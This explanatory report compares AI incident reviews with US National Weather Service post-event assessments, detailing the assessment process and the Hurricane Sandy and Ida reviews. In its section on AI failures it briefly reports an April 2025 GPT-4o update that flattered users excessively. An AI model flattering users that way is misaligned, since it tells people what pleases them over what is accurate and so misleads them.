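# Reviewing AI failures the way weather agencies review missed and poorly communicated hazards

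## What is a post-event review, and why look at weather agencies?

An organisation holds a post-event review after an accident, disaster or failure to work out what happened, why, and what should change. Armies, hospitals, transport authorities and weather agencies all hold them. When a tornado or flood kills people, the US National Weather Service, which issues the country's public forecasts and warnings, may appoint a team to examine its own performance in what it calls a service assessment. Companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) now have their own failures to examine, but their methods are new and uneven. Weather agencies have been holding reviews for longer, and their experience includes reviews that went wrong.

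### Forecasts, watches and warnings

A hazard is a physical event that could do damage, such as a tornado, flood or heatwave. A forecast is a prediction of future weather. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), the agency's instruction on scoring its own forecasts, compares a forecast to an experiment that starts with the forecaster's hypothesis and isn't finished until someone checks the outcome.

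Public messages about hazards come in grades. Under the National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions*, a watch means that the risk has risen significantly, although forecasters still do not know where or when the event will strike, or whether it will strike at all. Its purpose is to give people who need time to prepare a chance to start. A warning means that the event has begun or is very likely, and that it threatens life or property. (An advisory carries the same degree of certainty as a warning, but covers events that cause significant inconvenience.)

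Lead time is the number of minutes between the issue of a warning and the start of the event. If a forecaster issues a tornado warning at 5.00 and the tornado touches down at 5.13, the lead time is 13 minutes. A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, and a miss is an event that no warning preceded. From counts of these, forecasters calculate two standard scores, which the National Severe Storms Laboratory, or NSSL, a US government research centre, sets out as follows:

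- Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose ten tornadoes strike a region in a year. Forecasters warn of eight of them and issue four more warnings that no tornado follows. Their probability of detection is 8/10, or 80%, and their false alarm ratio is 4/12, or about 33%. Improving one score tends to worsen the other, because forecasters who warn more readily usually catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms. The National Weather Service accepts that forecasters may be right to deliberately over-forecast a rare event, such as fog at airports, when a miss would have very serious consequences.

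### Developers, deployers and incidents

In AI, the developer builds a model and the deployer uses it in a product, service or workplace. One company can be both. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, such as running code or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text.

A transcript records one AI run, including its instructions, its actions and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists what an investigator would hope to recover after an incident: the user's prompts, the data returned by other software, the tools the agent used and the points at which it chose one course over another. Investigators of AI failures can use such a record roughly as weather reviewers use archived radar images and a log of issued warnings.

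*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows a single incident through three investigators with different access to this evidence. The developer has the fullest, "white-box" access to the system, the deployer has partial access, and a regulator works from the outside. The three may reach different conclusions simply because they could examine different things. Some of the evidence also disappears sooner than the rest, so the paper proposes an order for collecting it.

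An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, shows that definitions vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near-harm as well as harm. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers only actual harm, and laws tend to be narrower still. The broad sense suits a discussion of reviews because a near miss can expose the same fault as a disaster while doing much less harm. Nobody has settled how to count incidents either. One faulty model that misleads people in a thousand products might count as one incident or a thousand.

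### Three forms of inquiry

The quickest kind of review is the after-action review, an informal debriefing in which the people who handled an event go over their own work. The US Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) gives it four parts: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what went right or wrong, and how to do the task differently next time. The Army also runs a formal version, which leaders plan six to eight weeks ahead, but the informal one takes almost no preparation. In the guide's example, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post discusses the fight on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members.

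The main advantage of this kind of review is speed, since memories are fresh and the squad can correct its mistakes the same day. Participants can also speak candidly, if leaders protect their freedom to do so. The US Army tells leaders to avoid the atmosphere of a critique because a critique usually gives one person's view and discourages everyone else from talking. The weakness is that participants can report only what they saw. A forecast office that debriefs after a flood will know when it sent the warning, but may not know whether anyone downstream received it.

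An assessment by an appointed team can find that out. The organisation under review names the members, who collect records, interview people and write a report. The National Weather Service draws its teams from inside and outside the agency, and they examine what happened before, during and after the event. This kind of review suits questions that involve several offices or depend on how the public used a warning. Insiders know how the work is done, which helps them judge what a forecaster could reasonably have seen at the time. But the organisation chooses who reviews its conduct, and readers have to take that into account when a report is lenient towards management.

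In an independent investigation, the organisation under review neither appoints nor controls the investigators. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Its cases involve weather often enough that the National Weather Service (2024) keeps a written procedure for supporting accident investigations, most of which are the NTSB's.

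The NTSB has also reviewed the work of private forecasters. After Amtrak's Southwest Chief, a passenger train, derailed near Kingman, Arizona, in 1997, the board examined the flash flood warnings that a company called WeatherData had supplied to its railway clients. *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board*, an essay by the meteorologist whose company supplied the warnings, describes a thorough and professional inquiry that cleared the firm. That outcome is likely to have made the author think well of the board, but the case still shows an advantage of this form of review, because investigators who worked for neither the forecaster nor the railway could trace the warning from one to the other. Such a body needs legal powers and a permanent staff, however, which makes it a poor fit for small or frequent failures.

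An outside investigation falls between an appointed team and an independent board. People from outside the organisation do the work, but they need its consent for access, so they may be only partly independent.

### Disaster forensics

All of these inquiries can stop too early. A review may establish that a warning went out late without examining why so many people lived on the flood plain. Disaster forensics is the systematic reconstruction of why a hazard became a disaster, including the decisions and conditions behind the immediate failure. *A systematic review of forensic approaches to disasters* found that two methods, Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN) and the Post-Event Review Capability (PERC), dominate the research under this name.

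FORIN came out of an international research programme on disaster risk. In *Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN)*, Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues (2016) start from the premise that a physical event triggers a disaster but human choices explain much of the loss. They ask investigators to first describe the triggering event, the exposure of people and property to it, the social and economic structure of the communities it struck, and the institutions that governed them. Investigators then look for root causes, such as population growth, land use, environmental damage and poverty.

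If a flood destroyed a housing estate, a FORIN investigator would ask how high the water rose and how many houses stood in its path, then whether zoning rules covered the land, when officials had last updated them and whether builders obeyed them. If builders ignored the rules, the investigator would ask why. Oliver-Smith and colleagues suggest looking at commercial interests, corruption and a shortage of trained public servants. For them, "the houses stood on a flood plain" is a description that still needs an explanation. Sometimes the explanation is an earlier attempt at protection, because flood-control dams can give people false confidence and draw more of them onto land that the dams only partly protect.

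The method does not aim to find culprits, but its creators think investigators have a duty to address responsibility where the evidence raises it. They expect responsibility to be spread across many institutions and many years. This is probably true of most disasters, but it is also the method's main drawback for an agency that wants to know what to change before the next storm season, because a forecast office can do little with a finding about decades of land policy.

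PERC is more practical. Keating and colleagues (2016), from a research institute in Austria, ISET International and Zurich Insurance Group, introduced it as a way to analyse a disaster as a whole and produce recommendations that people can carry out. Reviewers ask what worked and what failed in managing the risk, from choices made long before the event through preparation, response and recovery. If a hospital loses power in a flood, for example, the review would cover the emergency response and also ask who put the generators in the basement and whether the rebuilt hospital will have them there again.

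*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly traces AI incidents to the system's design, the context in which it ran and errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misreading a request. An investigator who stops at the misread request, like one who stops at the flooded house, misses the earlier decisions that contributed to the damage. Somebody gave the agent access to the files it deleted, and somebody decided how many customers would depend on it. That second decision is the closest equivalent in AI to building on a flood plain.

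### Why weather agencies?

A weather service issues uncertain judgements, and most people receive them second-hand. The State of Maine's *Watch, Warning and Advisory Criteria*, for instance, directs residents to weather radio or local broadcasters for warnings. The service can therefore fail in two ways. It can miss the hazard, so that a flood arrives with no warning or with one that badly understates it. Or its forecasters can see the hazard, but the message reaches people too late, never reaches them, or leaves them unsure what to do.

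Routine scores record missed hazards but reveal very little about failed messages. A tornado warning issued 20 minutes ahead counts as a hit even if nobody acted on it. The National Weather Service recognises this problem by distinguishing a forecast's quality, or how well it matched what happened, from its value, or how much it helped somebody make a better decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. In 2022 the agency said it was in the early stages of measuring value objectively. Until it can, it has to learn about failed messages mostly by asking people, which is much of the reason to send a team after a deadly storm even when the scores are already in.

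AI failures include both missed hazards and poorly communicated ones. OpenAI missed a hazard in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Its tests had not shown how much the updated model would flatter users. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, sometimes invents text. OpenAI had warned against using it in high-risk settings, but the warning failed, and the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that medical centres were using tools built on the model.

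The Whisper case also shows that a developer's warning has to pass through an intermediary, the deployer, before it can protect a patient, much as a flood warning has to pass through a broadcaster. Information about failures has to travel back the other way. AI companies are worse off here than forecasters, who can check each warning against weather observations. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of cases. They also find no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

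People who write about AI incidents have so far looked mostly to aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe how aviation's safety record inspired the public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on press reports and have no equivalent of aviation's investigators. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, see a use for a safety board that would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts a model from medicine, the meetings in which hospital staff review deaths and complications. Any clinician could trigger a review of an AI error or near miss, and a multidisciplinary panel would classify the failure and assign the corrective action.

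A limited search found no proposal to review AI incidents on the model of weather service assessments, so the comparison is this report's own analysis. Its obvious weakness is that developers make the model, whereas forecasters do not make the storm. The comparison is useful because AI companies still mostly review their own failures. A weather agency begins a service assessment on its own authority, and an AI company could do the same, whereas an aviation-style board would need a legislature to create it.

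## How does a weather service assessment work?

The National Weather Service runs its assessments under Instruction 10-1606, an internal rulebook that it has rewritten several times. The August 2016 edition, the National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2016), covers the whole process, from deciding to hold an assessment to publishing the report. There is probably a newer edition, because Murphy (2018), in *Rescission of NDS Procedural Directive 10-1602 Service Evaluation*, withdrew a separate instruction that the agency was folding into 10-1606, and the 2016 edition has no section corresponding to it. The basic scheme seems to have survived. The National Weather Service's *Office Evaluation* (2021) lists the same three kinds of review as the 2016 edition, and the index of directives in the National Weather Service's *Operations & Services*, which has entries up to July 2023, includes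 10-1606 without marking it as rescinded. Deadlines and job titles may have changed since 2016.

### What starts an assessment

A national service assessment follows a significant weather, ocean or geological event that led the agency to issue warnings or do other operational work. Managers may order one if the event meets any of five conditions:

- It caused multiple deaths.
- It put numerous people in hospital.
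- It had a significant economic impact on a large area or population.
- It drew extensive national public interest or media coverage.
- It drew an unusual level of attention to the agency's own work from the media, emergency managers or elected officials.

None of these conditions requires a bad forecast. A hurricane that forecasters predicted almost perfectly would still qualify if it killed several people, and the team could then ask why they died despite the warnings. The fifth condition allows complaints to start a review even when a storm did little physical harm. This is useful because an emergency manager may notice a confusing message that would not show up in routine scores. But if forecasters badly misjudged a storm that weakened before it reached a town, and nobody outside the agency noticed the mistake, the event would meet none of the five conditions.

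The agency sets no numerical thresholds for these conditions. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessments* (2003) was just as loose, referring to a "significant number" of deaths without specifying how many. Managers can therefore review a small but instructive event, or decline to review a deadly one, without breaking any rule.

Senior managers make the decision. Under the 2016 rules, it belongs to an executive sponsor, normally the agency's chief operating officer. If an event affected several parts of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, the sponsor may be a NOAA official. The Performance and Evaluation Branch, the headquarters unit that administers the programme, advises the sponsor before the decision. So do the directors of the affected regions, whose offices the team would examine, and of the National Centers for Environmental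 Prediction (NCEP), which produce national forecasts and run the computer models behind them. On its public website, however, the National Weather Service gives the decision to the Office of the Administrator.

### The charter

Once the sponsor has agreed in principle and the team has formed, the branch drafts a charter with the team leader and the affected regions. It attaches the charter to a memorandum explaining why the event deserves an assessment, and the process starts when the sponsor signs the memorandum. The charter sets out the team's purpose, the event, the recommended questions, the limits of the team's authority, the schedule, the duty to report progress, the members and the confidentiality rules. The agency calls its teams "independent entities within the NWS" and normally lets them decide, within the charter's terms, where to go and what to investigate.

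The agency's sample charter covers the blizzard of 22–24 January 2016, which dropped 18 to 36 inches of snow from West Virginia to south-eastern New York. Baltimore-Washington airport recorded 29.2 inches, its highest total for any storm. A gust reached 85 miles per hour at Assateague, Virginia, and the water at Cape May, New Jersey, rose 0.1 feet higher than during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to preliminary data.

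The charter sent the team to look into four subjects:

- **Messages and support for decisions.** How well had the agency communicated its uncertainty about the storm's northern edge to the public, local officials and the media?
- **Forecasts and warnings.** Were they timely, accurate, specific, clear and consistent? Had the forecast offices coordinated well with the national Weather Prediction Center, and had the agency made good use of the Eastern Region's operations centre?
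- **Snow measurements.** Had observers at Reagan National Airport, whose figures had caused a controversy, followed the guidelines, and were the guidelines any good?
- **Computer models.** Why might the models have struggled with the sharp boundary between heavy and light snow around New York and southern New England?

The first of these subjects also covered an earlier snowfall. On Wednesday 20 January, two days before the blizzard, about an inch of snow paralysed the Washington region, even though forecasters had predicted it well. The charter described this as a separate event but still instructed the team to find out whether talk of the coming blizzard had drawn attention away from the warning about what should have been "a nuisance snow".

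A review of forecast accuracy alone would have passed over that Wednesday, since the forecast was right. It would also have missed a possible cause in the agency's own conduct. Forecasters who devote their briefings to Friday's blizzard may leave road crews and commuters less prepared for Wednesday, even if they make no errors. Under the charter, the team had to test whether this had happened.

The team could obtain every forecast product and log from the offices most affected, interview any weather service employee it thought necessary, and recommend improvements. It could also speak to emergency managers, transport officials and journalists. The charter capped total expenses at $20,000 and required the team to use telephone or video interviews where they were more efficient than travel.

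Two other terms gave the organisation under review a role in the assessment. An expert from NCEP was to write the section on the models' performance, although NCEP's modelling centre was one of the bodies the team had to evaluate. The team leader also had to send a group of managers, including the director of the Eastern Region, a weekly message listing the people interviewed and any important findings. An employee who criticised the region's management could therefore expect the director to learn that the interview had taken place, though not necessarily what the employee had said.

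### Who sits on the team

The chief operating officer, the directors of the affected regions, NCEP and headquarters choose the team's members by consensus, and the leader has a say once appointed. Under the 2016 rules, every national team needs an agency expert on the type of event, someone from the agency with experience of field operations, an outsider with relevant expertise, and a social or behavioural scientist. In the National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2010), a behavioural scientist was preferred but not required, while a public affairs officer had a guaranteed seat. The 2016 edition reversed those priorities, which makes sense for an agency that wants to know how people understood a warning and what they did about it.

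Other rules keep the people under review from dominating the team. A leader from the weather service must come from outside the affected region. If the event struck one region, no more than two of the agency's team members may come from it. If it struck two or three regions, no more than three may come from those regions combined. The agency may relax these limits when it needs an unusually large team.

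If a team has a leader and a co-leader, at least one must come from outside the weather service. But a team can have a single leader who works for the agency, so the rule does not guarantee outside leadership.

People from outside the agency can join the team as members only if they hold a government role. Most members are federal employees, but elected state, local or tribal officials, or people they designate, can also serve. Anyone else can take part only as a consultant, who cannot join the team's deliberations or vote on its conclusions. A university sociologist, for example, can explain to the team how residents interpreted a flood warning but must leave before the members deliberate. The agency changed its membership rules in 2016 to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on panels that advise the federal government. The change also limited leadership to people from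 government. In 2010, the agency could choose a leader from the wider meteorological community if an insider's leadership might look like a conflict of interest.

The blizzard team began work in February 2016, six months before the new edition, so it illustrates the agency's practice but cannot test the revised rules. Its six members were:

- Thomas Johnstone, the leader, who ran the forecast office in Corpus Christi, Texas
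- Kevin Barjenbruch, from the Salt Lake City office
- Bruce Smith, who ran an office in Michigan
- Andy Nash, who ran the office in Burlington, Vermont
- Alan Gerard, from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, which belongs to NOAA but not to the weather service
- Cedar League, a social scientist based in Helena, Montana

Four of the six team members came from the agency's own forecast offices, including the team's only leader. The team's five named consultants included a Federal Highway Administration official and an epidemiologist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

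### Gathering the evidence

Fieldwork usually begins when the team can reach the area safely and local officials have time to talk. In 2003 the agency expected this wait to last two or three days in most cases, and up to several weeks after a long river flood. The blizzard team first met on 28 February, five weeks after the storm. Some evidence won't last that long, so the agency may send a separate quick-response team to survey the damage from the ground and the air after an extreme event, such as a tornado in the top categories of the damage scale.

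Before they travel, team members should read any after-action review of the event and the action items from earlier assessments. The agency also offers and strongly recommends, but does not require, training in root cause analysis, a set of methods for tracing a failure back past its immediate cause. The office under review copies its forecasts, internal discussions and logs for the team, and arranges the team's interviews with emergency managers, journalists and elected officials. The office knows whom to call, but the people it knows best may be those it has served best. The team is free to find other people to interview, and a careful leader would do so, especially to reach residents who never received the warning.

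### The 180-day timetable

The agency allows 180 calendar days to complete an assessment. The final deadline is fixed, but the dates for individual stages are guidance. A team that deploys late may count the 180 days from the day it deploys.

| Days | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | The team forms, visits the area and gathers evidence |
| 11–70 | The team writes a draft and sends it to the Performance and Evaluation Branch |
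| 71–91 | The branch and the team edit the draft |
| 92–108 | Affected offices and subject experts comment |
| 109–121 | The team answers the comments and revises |
| 122–130 | The chief operating officer's staff review the draft |
| 131–143 | The team responds and prepares a briefing |
| 144 | The leader briefs senior managers |
| 145–152 | Those invited to the briefing send final comments |
| 153–163 | Lawyers, legislative affairs and public affairs staff review the report |
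| 164–170 | The executive sponsor signs |
| 171–177 | The agency circulates the report internally |
| 178–180 | The agency briefs outsiders and publishes |

The team spends ten days collecting evidence and sixty writing. Editing, review and release take the other 110 days, about three-fifths of the total. The blizzard charter set a similar schedule, with a week of visits from 29 February to 4 March, a draft due by 2 May and a leadership briefing around 28 June.

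The official time limit for an assessment rose from 90 days in 2003 to 180 by 2010. In a policy directive, the National Weather Service (2009) said it would measure the effectiveness of assessments through "conformance to deadlines" and the tracking of recommendations. The agency's *NWS Performance and Evaluation* (2021) changed the first measure to "conformance to policy". The deadline is part of the policy, so the new wording does not excuse a late report, but it no longer singles out lateness.

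### Eight steps of review

The draft goes through eight steps between the team's desk and the public.

1. The branch edits it for content, technical accuracy and format, working closely with the leader.
2. The affected regions and offices, NCEP and other experts comment. People whose work the report criticises can correct its mistakes at this point, and they can also ask for gentler wording.
3. The draft findings and recommendations go to the Mission Delivery Council, an internal body that later helps to decide which recommendations become requirements, and to the head of training. They look for anything that might affect operations, systems or training.
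4. The chief operating officer's staff check the draft against agency policy.
5. The leader briefs the council and justifies each finding and recommendation. NOAA leaders, lawyers, public affairs staff and a representative of the employees' union should also attend.
6. Those who attended have five working days to send final comments.
7. NOAA's lawyers, legislative affairs staff and public affairs staff recommend changes.
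8. The executive sponsor signs the report.

The seventh step deserves the most suspicion. In its rules for regional assessments, the agency explains that these reviewers look for legal implications and the concerns of constituents and the media. An entirely accurate report could still worry all three offices. They also see the report after everyone with technical knowledge has finished commenting, so those experts would have little chance to notice if a change made for appearances obscured something.

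As a safeguard, nobody may change the report without the leader's express consent, and the agency states that this rule overrides anything in the eight steps that might suggest otherwise. Reviewers can recommend changes, but the leader decides. Until publication, the leader's usual grade and position do not count in the chain of command, so a leader who heads a local forecast office can reject an edit from a far more senior official.

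However, the leader cannot publish the report without the sponsor's signature, and the instruction has no procedure for cases where the leader refuses an edit and the sponsor refuses to sign. The leader also has to return to an ordinary government job afterwards.

In 2010, the signature on a report meant that the agency would make a good-faith attempt to carry out all the recommendations. By 2016, it meant that the agency would "thoroughly consider" carrying them out as written, but might choose another solution that was cheaper, quicker or more effective. This weaker promise is probably more realistic, because a team that has spent a week in the field may diagnose a problem correctly and still propose an impractical remedy. Headquarters tracks whichever actions the agency adopts.

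### Confidential drafts and urgent findings

Until publication, members must treat everything the team collects, writes or discusses as confidential. Each page of the circulated draft is labeled as exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. Local offices may not release information collected for the assessment without the leader's consent, apart from data they would normally give the public. After publication, anyone can request the supporting documents under the Act, though its exemptions still apply.

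Confidentiality protects people from early conclusions that the team may later withdraw, but it could also leave a dangerous fault in place for six months. The agency therefore makes an exception for urgent findings. The leader must share critical information with the sponsor as soon as practical, particularly about problems that the agency could fix quickly. The agency also strongly encourages leaders to contact the offices concerned before the report comes out. For example, if a team learns in its first week that a fault is keeping one county's flood warnings off weather radio, the leader can tell the technicians that day, months before the public report explains what went wrong.

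### What goes into the report

A report describes the event and its impact, the performance of the agency's offices and the response of the people who received the forecasts and warnings. The agency wants the report to be readable, complete and as short as possible. It tells authors to support their statements with evidence, leave out opinions and be wary of sweeping claims of success, especially when the report recommends more than a few improvements.

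The 2003 edition strictly defined the report's main statements. A fact is important but requires no action, such as the number of thunderstorm warnings an office issued and their average lead time. A finding is important and requires action, and each finding leads to exactly one recommendation. In the agency's example, the finding is that a county has no network of SKYWARN spotters, the volunteers who report severe weather. The recommendation is for the local forecast office to prepare a specific plan to create one with emergency managers, the police and amateur radio groups.

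A recommendation must be clear, specific, achievable and trackable. The agency's example of a bad one is that an office "should continue to work with" emergency managers to publicise weather radio, because nobody could ever say the office had finished. The one-to-one rule makes recommendations easy to track, but it works better for a single gap, such as a missing spotter network, than for a problem with several causes. If residents ignored a warning because it was vague, late and one of many that month, the authors would have to split the problem into separate findings, and readers might miss how the causes combined.

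A report may praise people by name, but it may attribute deficiencies only to an office or a higher level of the agency, not to an individual or even a job title. The agency does not explain this rule, but the rule presumably makes employees readier to admit mistakes and directs attention to staffing, training and equipment. It cannot guarantee anonymity, since a forecast office is small enough for colleagues to guess who was on shift. It may also make a manager's poor decision look like a failing of the whole office.

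The agency normally briefs or notifies the relevant members of Congress the day before it releases the report. It then posts it online and may hold a media briefing or issue a press release.

### Regional assessments and after-action reviews

If headquarters does not order a national assessment, a region can choose to hold its own after an event with a smaller impact. The region picks the team and does not have to follow the national rules on membership. It has 60 days to produce a draft and 120 to finish. Headquarters staff review the draft within two weeks, and the lawyers and the public and legislative affairs offices also see it. The agency publicly announces the finished report. But the regional director, who is responsible for the offices under review, can approve the assessment, influence who conducts it and sign the final report.

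The weather service's after-action review is even quicker, with participants meeting for no more than two hours, often by conference call. A facilitator, ideally someone who was not involved, leads them through what happened, what went well and what they could improve. The agency asks for specifics about who did what and when, why they made their decisions, and what resulted. Detailed scientific study of the storm happens separately. The facilitator may record the session only if everyone present agrees.

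An office might hold one of these debriefings after a drill, a complaint from an emergency manager or a computer failure. A debriefing can also inform a larger investigation. Before the blizzard team started, three regional headquarters had held after-action reviews, and NCEP had held one covering eight of its nine centres. The team's charter required it to use these reviews as a base for its investigation. Participants in a debriefing should also advise senior leaders early about whether the event needs a regional or national assessment, so the people whose work is in question help decide whether anyone else will examine it.

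The agency's template for debriefing summaries is marked "LIMIT TO NWS ONLY: DO NOT REDISTRIBUTE" and says the summary is not for public release. Keeping the summaries private protects candour, but the agency's director can request a debriefing instead of a service assessment, and the agency suggests holding one when several people have died and no assessment is planned. So after some deadly storms, the weather service's only review of its own performance may be a two-hour discussion whose summary stays inside the agency.

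## What do the assessments find, and are their recommendations carried out?

The National Weather Service's national assessments of Hurricane Sandy, in 2012, and Hurricane Ida, in 2021, both dealt with storms that forecasters had predicted fairly well. As each storm lost its tropical character near the north-eastern United States, people struggled to tell from the agency's messages how dangerous it still was. Because the storms were nine years apart, the second assessment also gives some idea of what happened to the first one's recommendations.

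### Sandy and the missing hurricane warning

Sandy came ashore near Brigantine, New Jersey, on the evening of 29 October 2012. It directly killed 72 people in the United States, 41 of them by storm surge, seawater that a storm pushes onto land. According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane/Post-Tropical Cyclone Sandy, October 22–29, 2012* (2013), errors in the track forecasts three and five days ahead were well below the five-year average.

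A hurricane that merges with colder weather systems can become what forecasters call post-tropical and remain just as dangerous. Forecasters expected this to happen to Sandy before landfall, and it did, by a few hours. The agency's policy at the time required local offices to issue ordinary wind and flood warnings for post-tropical storms, in place of the National Hurricane Center's hurricane warnings. Emergency managers and a governor did not want the type of warning to change during an evacuation, so on 26 October the agency decided to use the ordinary warnings from the start everywhere north of Duck, North Carolina. As a result, New Jersey and New York never came under a hurricane warning for Sandy.

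The agency disbanded an earlier team in November, as Freedman reported in *Weather Service Halts Review of Its Work During Sandy* (2012), and chartered a new ten-member team on 10 December. The new team spent a week in New York and New Jersey in January, then interviewed staff at the national centres and people at 13 media outlets. Its report came out in May 2013, within the 180-day limit.

Its interviewees disagreed about the decision. Many broadcasters and commercial forecasters thought it was a mistake, and one complained of having to explain what a post-tropical storm was "time after time" instead of telling people how to prepare. Most local emergency managers thought the type of warning had made no difference. Some in New Jersey feared a hurricane warning would have backfired, because Hurricane Irene had done less damage there than expected the year before.

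To find out what the public thought, the team relied on two telephone surveys by academic researchers, partly because federal paperwork rules made it hard to run its own. The first covered 538 coastal homeowners in the days before landfall, most of whom wrongly believed they were under a hurricane watch. The second, in March 2013, covered 607 adults in areas at risk of storm surge. Of these, 33% said they had evacuated for Sandy, compared with 30% for Irene, which did have hurricane warnings. The difference was not statistically significant. Among people who thought a hurricane watch or warning had been in force for Sandy, 58% had been very concerned, compared with 56% of those who thought there was some other type of warning and 39% of those who thought there was none.

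These results weaken the argument that the missing hurricane warning kept people at home, but they don't settle it. Respondents to the second survey were recalling what they had believed five months earlier, and Sandy and Irene were different storms, so nobody can tell how many more people would have left under a hurricane warning. In the same survey, 79% of respondents said the surge had affected their area more than they expected, which was probably a more serious failure than the missing warning.

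The team concluded that the decision had confused many people, partly because the policy was too rigid. It recommended letting the National Hurricane Center continue its warnings and advisories after a storm becomes post-tropical, if the storm still threatens life and property. The agency adopted the recommendation before the report came out. It issued a formal notice on 4 April 2013, attributing the change to the experience of Sandy and the team's draft recommendation. NOAA announced that the new policy would be in place by the start of hurricane season on 1 June.

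This recommendation quickly led to a change in policy, but it was easy to carry out. The National Hurricane Center had already proposed the change at a NOAA conference in 2012, and the agency mainly had to rewrite its own rules. The assessment added evidence for the change and perhaps urgency.

The team's highest priority, detailed maps of how far a surge would flood the land, was harder to carry out. The team wanted the maps ready for the 2014 season, but the National Hurricane Center's surge unit had only one full-time federal employee at the time. Earlier assessments had also recommended better surge products, and the team reprinted the most relevant recommendations from the Irene report in an appendix.

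Many of the people interviewed by the team that reviewed Sandy wanted a separate warning for storm surge, and by 2021 the agency was issuing one. Ida's surge killed one person, and the team that reviewed Ida thought early and frequent messages about the surge might be part of the reason. But Ida's surge struck a different coast, much of it behind levees, so a comparison with Sandy's 41 surge deaths cannot show how many lives the new warnings saved.

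### Ida and its "remnants"

Ida struck Louisiana as a Category 4 hurricane, the second-highest category, on 29 August 2021, and its remnants reached the north-east three days later. The National Weather Service's *August-September 2021 Hurricane Ida* (2023) puts the death toll at 87, of whom 53 died after the storm had stopped being tropical, nearly all of them in floods. In New York, 3.15 inches of rain fell on Central Park in an hour, and flash flooding killed 13 people in the city.

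The agency appointed 23 team members and five expert advisers, who split into three groups. In December 2021 one group visited the Gulf Coast and another the north-east, while the third remotely interviewed staff at the agency's own offices. Each group listed its own themes before they compared notes, so a problem that several groups listed is less likely to reflect one interviewer's opinions. The team spoke to forecasters, emergency managers, transport officials and journalists, but its account of its methods mentions no interviews with residents. Its evidence is therefore stronger on how officials understood the warnings than on how residents did.

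Forecasters anticipated the flood. The day before, the New York office said four to six inches of rain were possible. On the day of the flood, the national Weather Prediction Center warned that impacts could reach the level of a "flash flood emergency", the agency's term for a rare and catastrophic flood that severely threatens life. It issued this warning four to six hours before the local offices declared such emergencies around New York and Philadelphia. The centre had never made that prediction before, and the New York emergencies were the area's first.

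Even so, emergency managers overwhelmingly told the team that they had prepared for flooding but had not expected it to be so severe. The team found several weaknesses in the messages:

- **Flood watches looked alike.** The agency could label a flash flood warning by severity, but not the flood watch that precedes it.
- **Offices used different names for the storm.** Within one state, one office called it a tropical depression while its neighbour called it a remnant of Ida. Other offices mentioned only flooding. Pennsylvania's emergency operations centre had a plan for tropical systems but not for remnants, and its staff took "remnant" to mean a smaller threat.
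- **Some officials could not find the hourly rainfall forecast.** The rate of rainfall caused much of the damage, and flash flood warnings did include a figure for it.
- **Information moved between websites.** The agency had promoted the National Hurricane Center's site as the one place to look for tropical storms. Once Ida became post-tropical, another centre took over and the key graphics disappeared from that site.

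The names the offices used were all technically correct, but recipients misinterpreted them. The team recommended adding severity levels to flood watches, agreeing on one name for each decaying storm, and keeping a single website for as long as the storm remained hazardous.

The last recommendation closely resembles one the Sandy team made in 2013, when it asked the agency to show every warning on its websites regardless of which office issued it, and to design the sites around what users were looking for rather than around the agency's own structure. The Ida team found that the websites still followed that structure. The agency had quickly changed the rule about hurricane warnings after Sandy, but people could still lose track of a storm when one office handed it to another.

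The National Weather Service team also examined a false alarm in New Orleans. The National Hurricane Center had issued a surge warning that covered areas inside the city's flood defences. State and local officials relied on a Louisiana State University model that showed no risk there, and took no action. No surge flooding occurred there, but the team still treated the officials' response as a near miss, because a slightly different storm could have made it disastrous. It recommended that forecasters consult these officials before issuing such a warning, keep a longer list of contacts, and practise with them every year.

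The team also found that a data fault repeatedly filled a computer drive at the New Orleans office and practically stopped it from sending flash flood warnings. The Lake Charles office, which later covered for New Orleans, had the same software problem and had to pass the work to Mobile at least twice, once for more than six hours. The team blamed part of the delay in diagnosing the fault on the number of support teams involved, and suggested dedicated technical staff for offices in a hurricane's path.

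The report was very late. The team formed on 4 November 2021, so the 180-day limit expired on 3 May 2022, or in early June if the agency counted from the start of fieldwork. The team wrote the report that summer, after both dates. The agency published it in April 2023, after a full hurricane season had passed. That was about 17 months after the team formed, almost three times the limit.

Some people could still act on the findings before then. Team leaders can alert offices privately to urgent problems, and New York City's emergency managers had already rewritten their flash flood plan so that their level of response depends on whether the local forecast office rates the risk low, moderate or high. But officials in other cities, who might have learned from New York's experience, had to wait for the agency's public account.

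### What happens to a recommendation

Under the 2016 rules, every recommendation goes to the internal Mission Delivery Council. The council can decline to make a recommendation a requirement if it has a "well-defined, valid" reason, such as a lack of resources or later events that have made the recommendation obsolete. For each recommendation that becomes an action item, the council helps choose a responsible contact in each office and an expected closing date.

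Headquarters then tracks the items in a database called the Service Assessment Tracking System. An item stays open until the National Weather Service has carried it out or closed it for another reason. The agency's examples include a lack of resources, events that made the item obsolete, and a decision by senior leaders.

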